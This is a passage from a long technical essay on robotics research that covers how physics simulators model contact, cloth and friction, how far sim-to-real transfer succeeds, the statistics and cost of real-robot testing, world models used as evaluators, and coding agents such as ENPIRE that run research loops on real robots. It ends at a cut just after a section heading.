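The experiment would also show whether the new method's advantage grows with the dataset. A method that lowers the error by a fixed proportion saves the same fraction of the data at every scale, while one that raises the exponent saves a larger fraction as the dataset grows. π0.7's labels may have had the second effect, since they mattered most when the team included all its recordings, but the test covered only one familiar task.

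## Can simulation replace practice in the real world?

If simulators were accurate enough, robotics would need more computing instead of more real-world data. Suppose a company has 1,000 graphics processors and each one simulates 1,000 robots at real-time speed. At these invented figures, the company would produce Goldberg's 100,000 years of experience in about five weeks. No robot would break, and nobody would have to reset the scene between trials. Superhuman AI researchers could then do most of their robotics research on computers.

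*Accelerating Robotics at Software Speed*, a SoTA Letters essay by two robotics founders, makes a similar point but leaves open whether simulated data transfers to real robots, since simulators tend to get contact and deformable objects wrong. The founders are building a fleet of real robots for other developers to use, so they would benefit if real robots remained necessary. Goldberg, who also has a stake in real-world data, writes that simulation works well for robots that fly or walk but is "notoriously unreliable" for manipulation. This unreliability comes from how simulators handle contact.

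### One step of a simulation

A physics simulator divides time into short steps, often of one or two milliseconds. MuJoCo's *Computation*, part of the manual for a widely used simulator, lists 26 stages in each step. They amount to five tasks:

1. Use the joint angles to work out where every part of the robot is.
2. Find the surfaces that touch or are about to.
3. Work out how everything would move under gravity and the motors if nothing touched.
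4. Find the forces at the contacts.
5. Apply those forces, update the speeds and move everything to its new position.

The fourth task is the hard one. In the notation of *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, Geist and colleagues, 2026), slightly simplified, the simulator has to find forces f that satisfy

v_end = v_free + G × f × Δt

Here v_free is the velocity the contact points would have without contact forces, v_end is their velocity at the end of the step, and Δt is the length of the step. G describes how a force at one contact changes the velocity at every contact. If a hand holds a cup with three fingers, pressing harder with one finger affects the other two, so the simulator has to solve for all the forces together.

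The forces also have to obey two rules. One is that surfaces either press on each other or separate, but never both. If d is the gap between two surfaces, v_n is the speed at which they move apart and f_n is the force pressing them together, then

d + v_n × Δt ≥ 0 and f_n ≥ 0, and at least one of the two is zero

Suppose a simulated 1 kg block is 1 mm above a table and falling at 1 metre per second. In a 2-millisecond time step, it would end up 1 mm inside the table. A simulator that strictly forbids overlap pushes up with about 260 newtons, so that the block just reaches the surface, and with another 260 newtons in the next step to stop it. With 1-millisecond steps, the block reaches the surface almost unaided, and a single push of about 1,010 newtons stops it. The block comes to rest either way, but the peak force is about four times as high with the shorter step. The real force would depend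 on how much the block and table deform. A simulation can therefore get the motion right but the forces wrong, which is a problem for a robot that relies on touch.

The other rule is Coulomb's law of friction. The sideways force f_t can be at most μ times the pressing force:

f_t ≤ μ × f_n

While two surfaces stick, friction takes whatever value prevents sliding, up to this limit. Once they slide, friction equals the limit and acts directly against the motion.

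These rules are simple for one contact but hard to solve for many. Each contact can be separated, sticking or sliding. The forces depend on which of these states each contact is in, and the states depend on the forces, so the simulator has to solve for both together. Twenty contacts have about 3.5 billion possible combinations of states. Solvers don't have to try them all, but the exact problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The problem can also have many correct answers. For example, a rigid table with four legs can divide its weight between them in infinitely many ways without moving.

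### What simulators give up for speed

Most simulators solve an easier version of the problem. MuJoCo relaxes the press-or-separate rule and lets surfaces sink into each other slightly. The contact then behaves like a damped spring. Genesis' *Rigid constraint model* describes the same approach in a newer simulator, with the formula

a = −k × φ − b × φ̇

where φ measures how far the surfaces overlap, φ̇ is how fast that changes, k is the stiffness of the spring, b is its damping, and a is the acceleration that the simulator aims for to remove the overlap. This version has a single best solution, and standard methods find it quickly.

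Le Lidec, Jallet and colleagues (2023), in *Contact Models in Robotics*, compared the shortcuts in several simulators.

| Simulator | What it gives up | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bullet, ODE | The same friction limit in every direction | Friction is biased towards certain directions |
| MuJoCo, Drake | The strict press-or-separate rule | Sliding objects can push on each other across a small gap |
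| RaiSim | Friction that always directly opposes sliding | It can misjudge which contacts will slide |

The gap in the second row is about Δt × μ × the sliding speed. With 2-millisecond steps, a μ of 0.5 and a speed of 10 centimetres per second, the gap is 0.1 mm. That hardly matters for a foot on a floor, but robots insert some parts with a clearance of only 0.02 mm.

Le Lidec and colleagues also object that MuJoCo sets the softness of its contacts to make the calculation easier, with no physical justification. MuJoCo's manual defends soft contact on the grounds that all real materials deform, and that the parts of a robot that touch things are usually soft by design. This is a good argument for soft contact in general, but it doesn't show that the default softness matches any particular fingertip.

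### When a small error decides the outcome

*Lodos* (2026) simulates two round fingers pinching a 10 kg cube and lifting it. With a friction coefficient of 0.6, the grip can support up to 120 newtons, and the cube weighs about 98. Getting the cube moving takes more force than holding it still, so it slips by 6 mm in the first tenth of a second before the grip holds. If the real coefficient were 0.48, a fifth lower, the grip could support only 96 newtons and the cube would fall. Similarly, a policy trained on a simulated glass that is slightly rougher than the real one could learn a grip that always works in simulation but drops the real glass.

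It is also hard to know which value of the friction coefficient μ to use. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (Acosta, Yang and Posa, 2021) used recordings of 550 tosses of an acrylic cube onto a wooden table. Tilting the surface until the cube slid gave a μ of 0.18, but fitting three simulators to the tosses gave 0.10 in Drake, 0.22 in MuJoCo and 0.36 in Bullet. These fitted values probably compensate for other errors in each simulator, so a value that works in one may be wrong in another.

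Errors in simulated shapes matter just as much when parts fit tightly. *From Reach to Insert* (2026) tested real robots on putting pegs into holes. A policy trained by imitation succeeded in 76% of trials with a clearance of 1.5 mm, 24% with 0.25 mm and none with 0.05 mm. Small position errors built up, and the resulting forces shifted the peg in the gripper. If a simulated hole is a tenth of a millimetre too wide, a policy might not encounter jams until it runs on a real robot.

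### Cloth, cable, food and liquids

Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid block. A simulated coat made of 40,000 points needs 120,000 numbers for position alone, and its surfaces constantly touch one another. Cables have fewer points but can twist, stretch and catch on themselves. Food and liquids can also split and mix, so the list of objects can change during the task.

Engineers choose between several ways of simulating such materials.

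| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Finite elements | Divides the material into small pieces and calculates how each resists stretching and bending | Has to solve very large systems of equations |
| Position-based dynamics | Moves points directly until the distances between them are about right | Cloth can stretch unrealistically or pass through itself |
| Particle methods | Follow many small bits of material as they move, split and merge | Often need many particles and very short steps |

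*Real Garment Benchmark (RGBench)* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) found that Isaac Sim, which uses position-based dynamics for cloth, took 26.6 milliseconds to calculate one step for a cloth with 40,000 points. At 180 steps per simulated second, that is almost five times slower than real time. Simulation is attractive for walking robots because one processor can run many copies at once, but this advantage can disappear when the simulation includes even one detailed garment, such as a coat.

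Accurate simulation also requires knowing the material's properties. Hu and colleagues used laboratory machines to measure how much each fabric resisted stretching and bending. A household robot will handle clothes that nobody has measured, and a wet towel behaves differently from a dry one. Food is even less predictable, because the firmness of a tomato changes from day to day.

### How large are the errors?

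After Acosta and colleagues fitted the simulators to the cube tosses, the average position error was 13.5% of the cube's width in Drake, 14.9% in Bullet and 25.1% in MuJoCo. The average rotation error was between 16 and 22 degrees. The simulators reproduced inelastic impacts well but generally not bounces. Shortening the time step below about 0.7 milliseconds did not make any of them more accurate.

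The broadest comparison is *GAUGE* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which recorded about 1,560 trials with motion-capture cameras. The team measured each object's properties, entered them into Isaac Sim, Genesis and Newton, and left the other settings at their defaults. The table shows each simulator's error divided by the typical difference between a real trial and the average of the real trials. A value below 1 means the simulation was closer to that average than a typical real trial was.

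| Test | Most accurate simulator | Least accurate simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Metal cube on a turntable | 0.2 | 20 |
| Metal cube sliding down a slope | 0.6 | 2 |
| Stretching satin | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Satin sagging under its own weight | 8 | 20 |
| Flinging satin through the air | 9 | 128 |
| Stretching soft foam | 10 | 16 |
| Bouncing a rubber ball | 16 | 23 |

These ratios partly reflect how repeatable the real events were. Real slides down the slope varied about seven times as much as real bounces, so the ball's error was about 27 times the slide's as a ratio but only about four times the slide's in distance. Careful tuning would also reduce some of the errors. Still, no simulator was accurate on every test, and the one that was best on the turntable was by far the worst at simulating flung satin.

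Better methods can greatly reduce such errors. Hu and colleagues wrote a finite-element simulator that uses their fabric measurements. When it simulated folding a T-shirt, its error was 42% lower than PyBullet's and 58% lower than Isaac Sim's, and it ran at least three times as fast as Isaac Sim. For flinging, its error was 21% lower than PyBullet's. The team also repeated two tests from *Benchmarking the Sim-to-Real Gap in Cloth Manipulation* (Blanco-Mulero, Barbany and colleagues, 2023), which provides public recordings of real cloth. The new simulator's error was about half the previous best for slow movements but only slightly lower than MuJoCo's for fast ones.

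### Why walking transfers so well

A walking robot touches the world mainly with its feet, and the ground is usually firm and still. The most complicated object in the simulation is the robot, and its makers know its dimensions and masses. Small errors also matter less, because if a foot lands a centimetre from where the simulator predicted, the robot can correct its balance with the next step.

Acosta and colleagues used two simulators, Drake and MuJoCo, to reproduce the 50 milliseconds around each landing in 22 real jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot. They varied the stiffness and damping of the ground contact and found that a wide range of values gave similar results, which suggests that the exact physics of the contact mattered little. The remaining errors came mostly from differences between the real robot and the model of its body.

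Le Lidec and colleagues describe RaiSim as one of the first simulators to produce policies that worked on real four-legged robots, even though its friction model is approximate. But success on open ground doesn't carry over to stairs, doors and loose objects, which require more precise contact.

### Training for many worlds at once

Domain randomisation is the usual remedy for an inaccurate simulator. Engineers randomly vary the simulated world during training, so the policy has to work across a range of conditions, which they hope includes those in the real world. *Dex-One2Many* (2026), which trains a multi-fingered hand, varies the objects' mass and friction, the errors in their measured position and size, and the delay before the policy receives an observation.

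Randomising friction over a wide range can make the policy too cautious. Suppose a robot has to hold a paper cup that weighs 2 newtons between two fingers. If the coefficient of friction, μ, is 0.7, each finger has to press with 1.4 newtons, but if μ is 0.3, each needs 3.3. A robot that cannot sense slipping has to use the larger force every time, which might crush the cup. Acosta and colleagues note that randomisation works best when the range is small and the rest of the simulation is accurate.

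How engineers choose the range therefore matters. *DexSim2Real* (2026) compared three ways of choosing it with a dexterous hand. The new method, in the last row, uses a large pretrained model to guide the choice.

| Method | Pick and place: simulated, real | Stacking: simulated, real |
|---|---|---|
| Basic randomisation | 93.2%, 71.5% | 88.5%, 58.3% |
| Automatic randomisation | 94.1%, 78.2% | 85.3%, 65.1% |
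| Guided by a pretrained model | 96.8%, 92.3% | 93.1%, 85.7% |

The success rates are fairly close in simulation but differ by more than 20 percentage points on the real robot. A policy's score in simulation can therefore be a poor predictor of how well it will work on a real robot. The new system also combined several kinds of sensing, which may account for part of its advantage.

Another remedy is to fit the simulator to measurements. *A Physics-Consistent Benchmark for Contact-Rich Human-Robot Interaction in Assistive Care* (2026) used a robot arm to press on a medical training dummy and recorded how far the surface gave under each force. The team then adjusted the simulated forearm and abdomen until they responded like the dummy's. For the upper arm, it reused the forearm's values without checking them against the dummy, and real human tissue may differ from both the dummy and the simulation.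 A reliable fit needs separate measurements for each new material or body part.

### From the Rubik's cube to tight-fitting pegs

The best-known early transfer of manipulation from simulation to the real world was OpenAI's robot hand. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), a policy trained in simulation turned the faces of a real cube. Training randomized the simulation's parameters within set ranges. Policies failed to transfer when people chose those ranges manually, so OpenAI widened them automatically as the policy improved.

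The best policy succeeded in 60% of trials when the cube needed 15 quarter turns and in 20% when it needed 26, the most that any cube can require. The longer task takes 43 successful movements in a row, because the hand also has to flip the cube. A 20% success rate over 43 movements corresponds to about 96% per movement. The individual skill transferred quite well, but not reliably enough for such a long task.

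By 2026, some policies trained entirely in simulation were much more reliable. *InsertAnything* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a policy on one simulated task, putting a hexagonal peg into a hole. The policy then succeeded in 95% of trials across eight real insertion tasks that it had not practised. The system handled clearances as small as 0.02 mm and was the first to score 20 out of 20 on a shared peg-in-hole benchmark.

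Transfer from simulation to the real world worked less well for other tasks. *DEXTERA* (2026) built simulated scenes from single photographs to train policies for multi-fingered hands, and *AffordSim* (2026) trained policies to place, pour and hang objects.

| Work | Real tasks | Real robot data for training | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *InsertAnything* | Eight kinds of insertion | None | 95% |
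| *DexSim2Real* | Six tasks with a dexterous hand | None | 78% |
| *DEXTERA* | Six basic tasks with dexterous hands | None | 29% |
| *DEXTERA* | The same six tasks | Some, mixed with simulated data | 62% |
| *AffordSim* | Placing, pouring and hanging | None | 25% for the best policy |

Insertion has the highest success rate despite having the tightest tolerance. The parts are rigid and have simple shapes, and the policy can use force readings to find the hole, so it doesn't rely on the simulated position being exactly right. Insertion is also only one of the eight everyday contact skills in *ContactBench 1.0* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which include taking one utensil from a full drawer and turning a key within the hand.

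A low success rate on a real robot doesn't always mean the simulator is inaccurate. In *AffordSim*, the tasks that were hard on the real robot were also hard in simulation, so weak policies explain some of the failures. *Physically Accurate Rigid-Body Dynamics in Particle-Based Simulation* (2026) recommends testing a simulator separately, against motions that physicists can calculate exactly.

Adding a small amount of real data to simulation often helps. *Visual-Tactile Peg-in-Hole Assembly Learning from Peg-out-of-Hole Disassembly* (2026) used the fact that pulling a peg out is easier than putting it in. The researchers recorded 20 real removals for each known object, reversed them and mixed them with simulated practice. The resulting policy succeeded in 72% of real trials on average.

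### Simulators learned from video

A policy could practise inside the predictions of a world model trained on video instead of in a hand-written simulator. Nobody has to specify the shape, weight or friction of each object, and a scene can start from a photograph. The same model could in principle cover cloth, soup and doors, since video shows all of them.

Wang and colleagues tested six video models, including Google DeepMind's Genie 3 and Nvidia's Cosmos3, on simple events with rigid objects. They gave each model a picture and a written description, then measured the motion in the video it generated.

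| Event | Real value | Closest model |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration of a falling ball | 9.81 m/s² | 1.84 m/s² |
| Acceleration of a metal cube down a slope | 2.67 m/s² | 0.43 m/s² |
| Period of a pendulum | 1.06 s | 1.83 s |
| Momentum passed on by colliding metal balls | About 100% | 76% |

Apart from the closest model, none gave the ball an acceleration above 0.5 m/s². Some of the videos may be in slow motion, which makes a falling object appear to accelerate less. At half speed, it appears to have a quarter of its real acceleration, so a value of 0.5 m/s² or lower would mean the video was playing at less than a quarter of its real speed. The videos of colliding balls are more relevant to manipulation, because the models had to predict the result of a contact, but most attempts at these didn't produce a usable video.

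These were general-purpose video models, and one trained on robot recordings might better predict the results of a robot's actions. A world model did help an existing policy with familiar tasks in the 16-task planning experiment. But as Brooks pointed out, video leaves out force. A policy that practises in a model learned from video might exploit the model's errors, for example by lifting a glass it is barely touching. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Han, Luo and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts valid contact among the conditions for lasting gains from a robot's own experience.

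### Which errors could more thinking remove?

Better researchers could remove many of the errors caused by the simulator's own shortcuts. In one test in *Lodos*, a simulated arch of 25 stones slipped when the calculated contact points jumped between steps, and a better way of calculating contact kept it standing. The foam results in *GAUGE* also suggest that methods could improve, because the simulators were given the foam's measured stiffness and still made large errors. AI researchers could test improvements against the existing recordings without a laboratory.

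More computing power alone would help less. Shorter simulation steps did not help with the cube tosses, and Beker and colleagues write that simulating the microscopic bumps where surfaces touch is intractable at the scale of a robot. Even if it became possible, someone would have to measure the bumps on each object.

Friction, stiffness and exact shape depend on the individual object. Wang and colleagues note that two samples of the same material can differ because of surface treatment, manufacture, temperature or wear. *GPUSimBench* (2026) had professional laboratories determine friction and bounciness for its collision experiment and still treats the values as approximate. However, once a laboratory has measured a fabric, engineers can simulate it in thousands of garments and use it for any task, while a teleoperated recording shows one garment and one task. A robot could also take some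 measurements itself, by squeezing an object or tilting it until it slides.

An accurate simulation also requires measuring the robot. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) lists touch sensors, motors and contact physics as the main differences between simulated and real hands. Gears and soft fingertips wear down, so a simulator that matches a new hand may not match it after 100,000 grasps.

Some uncertainty would remain even with perfect measurements and unlimited computing. According to MuJoCo's manual, contact makes tiny differences grow quickly, both in simulators and in the real world. No simulator can predict exactly where a dropped spoon will come to rest, so a robot also has to notice what happened and respond.

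## How much does slow and noisy testing hold research back?

Simulators still model contact inaccurately, so researchers can't be sure a new policy beats the old one until they run both on a real robot. Real-world testing is slow because a robot does one trial at a time and somebody usually has to put the objects back afterwards. The results are also noisy, because the same policy can succeed in one trial and fail in the next.

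Jim Fan of Nvidia listed both problems among the lessons of 2025. He wrote that robots can do more than any existing software gets them to do, but that unreliable hardware limits how quickly engineers can improve the software. He also wrote that benchmarks are in disorder. Laboratories don't agree on robots, tasks or scoring rules, so each can announce the best result on a test it designed.

### From finished training to a trusted result

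Loading a policy can be simple. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a testing network in which policies run on remote servers, so an operator needs only a server's address to connect one to a robot. The first runs are riskier. Xu warns that one bad output can drive a joint past its limit at full torque and break the machine. RoboArena therefore tests each new policy on a few tasks, with a trained operator ready to step in, before sending it to other laboratories.

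For each trial, an operator sets out the objects, starts the policy, watches it and decides whether it succeeded. *AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) reports that comparing OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model, with its rivals took more than 2,500 trials and over 100 hours of labour. The AutoEval system resets and scores trials automatically. In Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), the longest task was coring and slicing an apple.

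| Step | Reported time |
|---|---|
| Running the apple task once | Up to 3 minutes |
| Running, resetting and scoring an OpenVLA trial by hand | About 2.4 minutes of labour |
| Running, resetting and scoring a trial automatically | About 2.9 minutes |
| Waiting for a new motor that is out of stock | 2 weeks |
| Getting from a new version of a policy to a real-robot result | Days or weeks |

The last two figures come from SoTA Letters, whose authors sell robot testing. SoTA Letters notes that a robot has hundreds of parts and works only when all of them do. In an invented example, if a robot has 200 parts and each fails once in 1,000 days on average, something breaks about every five days. If each repair takes half a day, the robot is available 91% of the time, but if each requires a two-week wait, it is available only 26% of the time. A laboratory with two-week waits could more than triple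 its testing by keeping spare parts.

### How many trials does a comparison need?

Researchers usually want 95% confidence, meaning that if two policies are equally good, the test wrongly finds a difference only 5% of the time. They also want 80% power, meaning that if there is a difference of the expected size, the test finds it 80% of the time. The number of trials for each policy is then roughly

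n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the true success rates. The table assumes that each trial takes three minutes, including the reset.

| True success rates | Trials per policy | Robot time for both policies |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 90% | 17 | 1.7 hours |
| 80% and 90% | 200 | 20 hours |
| 80% and 81% | 24,600 | 2,460 hours |
| 99% and 99.9% | 1,060 | 106 hours |

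Halving the difference between two policies' success rates roughly quadruples the number of trials needed to detect it. One robot working around the clock would need over 100 days to confirm a gain of one percentage point, which makes it hard to improve a policy through many small gains.

Most robotics experiments are far smaller. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual number at 10 to 60 trials. With 20 trials per policy, a test has only about a 14% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 80% and 90%, and the worse policy will get the higher score about one time in eight.

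Small tests are also poor evidence of reliability. A policy with a true success rate of 86% has a 5% chance of scoring 20 out of 20, the result that *InsertAnything* reported on its peg-in-hole benchmark. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or 150 hours at three minutes per trial.

Scoring mistakes also matter when success rates are close to 100%. At Toyota, a second group of people rescored about 27% of nearly 2,700 real trials and disagreed with the original verdict in 2.31% of the trials they rescored. If that share of success verdicts were wrong at random, telling a 99% success rate from 99.9% would take about 5,900 trials per policy instead of 1,060.

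### Lighting, wear and the person running the test

More trials don't correct an unfair comparison. Suppose a laboratory tests an old policy on Monday and a new one on Friday, and the gripper's pads wear smooth in between. The new policy may score lower even if it is just as good, and another thousand trials on Friday would make the wrong answer look more certain. A change in daylight can have the same effect, because policies rely on camera images. Zhou and colleagues also point to camera angles and differences between robots.

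The choice of objects can matter even more. In a test by Snyder and colleagues, one policy cleaned up a spill in 80% of trials with a towel and mug like those in its training data, but in only 28% with a different towel and mug. Two laboratories could therefore test the same policy on the same task and honestly report very different success rates.

Toyota's study shows the work needed to control such effects. To find out whether pretraining on about 1,700 hours of varied recordings helps a policy learn a particular task, the team compared pretrained policies with policies trained from scratch on one task. It ran 1,800 real trials, 50 for each combination of task, policy and condition. For each starting arrangement, the operator ran every policy once without knowing which was which, in random order so that gradual changes in lighting or wear would affect all of them about equally. To rebuild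 the arrangement each time, the operator lined up the live camera image with a picture of the intended scene.

Pretrained policies matched those trained from scratch while using three to five times less task-specific data. But even 50 careful trials were often too few to show which of two policies was better. On five long tasks that were not in the pretraining data, the difference in success rate was statistically significant for only two. The difference was significant for four when policies were scored on the share of steps they completed.

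The operator's judgement also affected the scores. On the real robot, the operator ended a trial when the policy succeeded, became dangerous or got stuck, whereas simulated trials had a fixed time limit. One policy turned a mug the right way up in 88% of real trials, but its success rate would have been only 50% under the simulator's time limit.

After the trials, Toyota's team found that its code had scaled some of the pretraining data incorrectly. Repeating the real-world tests would have cost too much, so the team checked the effect with a smaller experiment in simulation. It also did not measure how much results vary between policies trained with the same method, which would have required testing several policies from each method. The team warns that many robotics papers may be measuring statistical noise, and that details such as data scaling often matter more than a paper's new design.

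### Stopping a test early

A researcher who checks the results after every trial and stops as soon as they look significant will find too many false differences, because each check is another chance for a random difference to look significant. Snyder and colleagues developed a method called STEP that allows repeated checks. The researcher sets a maximum number of trials, and STEP spreads the permitted 5% risk of error across them. It calculates in advance which combinations of successes and failures justify stopping at each point.

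| Comparison | Observed success rates | Result with STEP |
|---|---|---|
| Less and more training, folding a towel | 56% and 92% | Settled after 19 to 23 trials each |
| Unfamiliar and familiar objects, cleaning up a spill | 28% and 80% | Settled after 8 to 13 trials each |
| Octo and OpenVLA, putting a carrot on a plate | 68% and 76% | Undecided after 100 trials each |

The team calculates that settling the third comparison would take at most about 500 trials per policy if the true rates match the observed ones. Early stopping therefore saves the most trials when one policy is much better, which is when testing already needed the fewest trials.

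Partial credit can help with closer comparisons. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, keep a running measure of the evidence, X, which starts at 1. After each pair of trials they update it:

X ← X × [1 + w × (r_new − r_old)]

Here r_new and r_old are the shares of the task that the two policies completed, and w is a weight between 0 and 1. The test stops when X reaches 20. If the new policy is no better, X has at most a 5% chance of ever getting that high. With w at 0.5, a pair in which the new policy completes 80% of the task and the old one 40% multiplies X by 1.2, so 17 such pairs in a row would end the test.

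The team applied early stopping to Toyota's results on five real tasks, which had taken 500 trials. It would have reduced the number of trials to 376 with success-or-failure scores and 286 with partial credit. The result for installing a bicycle brake rotor remained undecided under both scoring methods.

Comparing many policies takes even more trials. Ten policies make 45 pairs, and the simplest way to keep the overall risk of a false result at 5% is to divide that 5% equally among the pairs. Telling an 80% success rate from a 90% one would then take about 420 trials per policy instead of 200. *AnyRank* (2026) reduces the number of trials needed by reallocating the permitted risk among comparisons as results arrive.

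### Sharing and automating the tests

RoboArena tries to solve the benchmark problem without making every laboratory copy the same scene. Evaluators at seven universities, all using the same type of robot, chose their own tasks. They ran two policies from the same starting arrangement without knowing which was which, then recorded which did better. In the standard way of turning such preferences into a ranking, each policy gets an ability score θ, chosen to fit

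P(A beats B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(θ_B − θ_A))

A lead of 1 therefore means winning about 73% of the time. Atreya and colleagues also estimate how hard the tasks are, since a task that every policy fails gives little information about which is best.

RoboArena's evaluators made 612 pairwise comparisons among seven policies. To check the resulting ranking, they also ran the other five policies on each task, for 4,284 trials in total. The pairwise ranking matched the ranking from all the trials more closely than a conventional evaluation on 17 fixed tasks did, and about 100 comparisons were enough for a good match. This check somewhat favours RoboArena, because the full set of trials included its own comparisons.

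A ranking can be good overall and still leave the order of closely matched policies uncertain. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues needed 1,419 trials to separate all four policies in their analysis of RoboArena results. RoboArena also makes it difficult to change one condition at a time, so it is better at showing which policy works best than why.

AutoEval instead removes most of the human labour from testing. Its engineers collect about 1,000 images of successes and failures, which takes less than ten minutes, and use them to train a vision-language model to judge whether a trial succeeded. They also record about 100 demonstrations of resetting the scene, which takes less than two hours, and use them to train a second policy to reset it between trials. Setting up a new task takes one to three hours of human effort. A robot can then run about 500 trials a day, and in the team's tests a person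 had to step in about three times every 24 hours.

Zhou and colleagues report that the automatic results closely match those from tests run by people and are more reliable than those from SIMPLER, a simulator built to reproduce real test scenes. They demonstrated automatic testing on five tasks, including moving objects, opening and closing a drawer, and handling cloth. A robot can reset a drawer test by reopening the drawer, but it can't undo a task such as slicing an apple. Toyota's operators found cutting, mixing, liquids and scenes with many objects especially hard to reset, and these are common in household work.

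### Scoring policies without a robot

Toyota's team ran over 47,000 simulated trials, about 26 times as many as real ones. But simulated scores can miss large differences between policies. With the same time limit, one pretrained policy put a kiwi in the centre of a table in 70% of real trials and 9% of simulated ones. The policy trained from scratch succeeded in 20% of real trials and 13.5% of simulated ones, so the pretrained policy's large advantage in real trials did not appear in simulation.

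World models can also replace the robot in tests by generating what its cameras would see after each movement. A person or another model then judges whether the generated video shows the robot completing the task. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) argues that realistic video isn't enough, because a useful test must also match the policies' ranking, success rates and risks on the real robot.

Researchers usually measure agreement with the correlation r, which is 1 when predicted and real success rates lie exactly on a rising straight line. Some recent results are very high. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports an r of 0.983 for six policies with 90 sessions each. *ProWorld* (2026) reports 0.95 across 12 combinations of policy and task, against 0.33 and 0.67 for two other world models. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.88. *Physical Canvas* (2026), which models touch as well as vision, raised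 its average r from 0.602 to 0.885 by adding training on the state of the scene.

These figures overstate how much real testing the models could replace. In the first study, the world model received each policy's sequence of movements from the session, so the policy did not have to react to generated images. A high correlation is also easier to get when some policies nearly always fail and others nearly always succeed, so it doesn't show that a model can distinguish a policy that succeeds 80% of the time from one that succeeds 90% of the time.

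Mistakes in generated video also tend to make policies look better than they are. A policy that always fails on the real robot would score about 11% in generated video, according to *ProWorld*'s fitted line. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that tasks were easier in its world models than in reality. *DreamTrue* (2026) used a conventional simulator as its reference and found that a standard world model often showed failed grasps as successes. Better training reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, which is still most of the difference between success rates of 80% and 90%.

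Broader tests have given weaker results. In *WorldFailBench* (2026), the best of seven world models reached a correlation of only 0.597 for success rates, and 0.348 for failures in carrying out a movement. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) found that some world models ranked Octo above OpenVLA, the reverse of their real-world order.

Checking a world model also takes real trials. *PlayWorld* used 20 per policy, and *Persistent Robot World Models* used five for each task and policy. With 20 trials, a policy with a true success rate of 80% can easily score 65% or 95%, so some of the disagreement between a world model and reality may come from noise in the real trials. World models are already useful for discarding weak policies, but choosing between two good ones still requires trials on a real robot.

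### Can more robots buy the problem down?

For most comparisons, more robots can make testing faster. Twenty robots can do 20 hours of trials in one hour. At AutoEval's pace, about 115 robots could run 1,000 comparisons a week with 200 trials per policy, enough to tell an 80% success rate from a 90% one in each comparison. A well-funded company could afford that for simple tabletop tasks. Testing holds research back today largely because laboratories have few robots, the robots break, and people have to look after them.

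Testing on a larger fleet takes care because no two robots are identical. Toyota's test stations, for example, had noticeably different camera positions. Each policy therefore has to run on every robot, or on a random selection of them, so that researchers don't mistake a better-adjusted robot for a better policy. Reinforcement learning would compete for the same robots, since it also needs many real-world attempts.

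More robots help less when each experiment depends on the result of the last. Even with unlimited robots, a round of tests on the apple task takes at least as long as one attempt, which can last up to three minutes. Laboratories now wait days or weeks, so testing could get much faster before reaching this limit.

Durability is the main exception, because a hundred robots working for one day can't show how worn a gearbox will be after 100 days.

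## What happens when AI agents do the robotics research?

In 2026, several laboratories had coding agents do some or all of the work of robotics research, from resetting the scene to deciding what to try next. Coding agents are language models that write programs, run them and act on the results by themselves.

NVIDIA's Eureka (2023) was a precursor that ran only in simulation. A language model wrote a reward function, the program that scores a robot's behaviour during reinforcement learning. Eureka trained a policy using that score, and the language model then rewrote the reward function based on the training statistics. As Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *ENPIRE*, such a loop needs trials that take little time and effort, and Eureka's simulator ran thousands of attempts a minute. A later version, DrEureka, also chose how to randomise the simulation, but its policies ran on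 a real robot only after the revisions had stopped.

ENPIRE, from NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, runs the whole loop on real robots.

### How ENPIRE works

In the first stage, people and agents build a task that resets and scores itself. A person records a few minutes of successes and failures and specifies how accurate and fast the scoring has to be. The agent then writes a scoring program and improves it against those examples. For a zip tie, the program uses two cameras to check that the strap passes through the head, and returns a result in under 150 milliseconds. For pins, it combines camera images with the gripper's height and the force on it. The agent also writes a routine that puts the objects back, and people assess how well it works. Limits on the robot's movements and grip force let it run unattended, because a failed attempt stalls the robot instead of breaking something.

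In the second stage, the agents work without people. Each one reads earlier results and published papers, chooses a change, edits the training code and runs the new policy on its robot. If the success rate rises, the agent keeps the change. It can use imitation learning, reinforcement learning, hand-written control programs or a mix of these. The full fleet has eight stations, each with two arms, a graphics card and its own agent. The agents share their code and copy changes that worked for others.

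One team of agents tried more than 80 ideas for pin insertion in about three hours. NVIDIA's *ENPIRE* project page shows how much some of those ideas raised the team's average success rate.

| Change | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Keeping the policy close to the demonstrations during reinforcement learning | 10.8 |
| Mixing demonstrations into the robot's own practice data | 3.8 |
| Compensating for the arm's controller | 1.3 |
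| Training on smaller batches of data | 0.9 |
| Adjusting how strongly the policy stays close to the demonstrations | 0.4 |

These are all established techniques, and the agents' contribution was to find a combination that worked. One version of the timeline also has a step called "re-evaluate", which gained 12.5 points, more than any change in the table. If the agents only repeated the test at that step, their scores were noisy enough to hide most of the other gains or produce them by chance.

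### What 99% means

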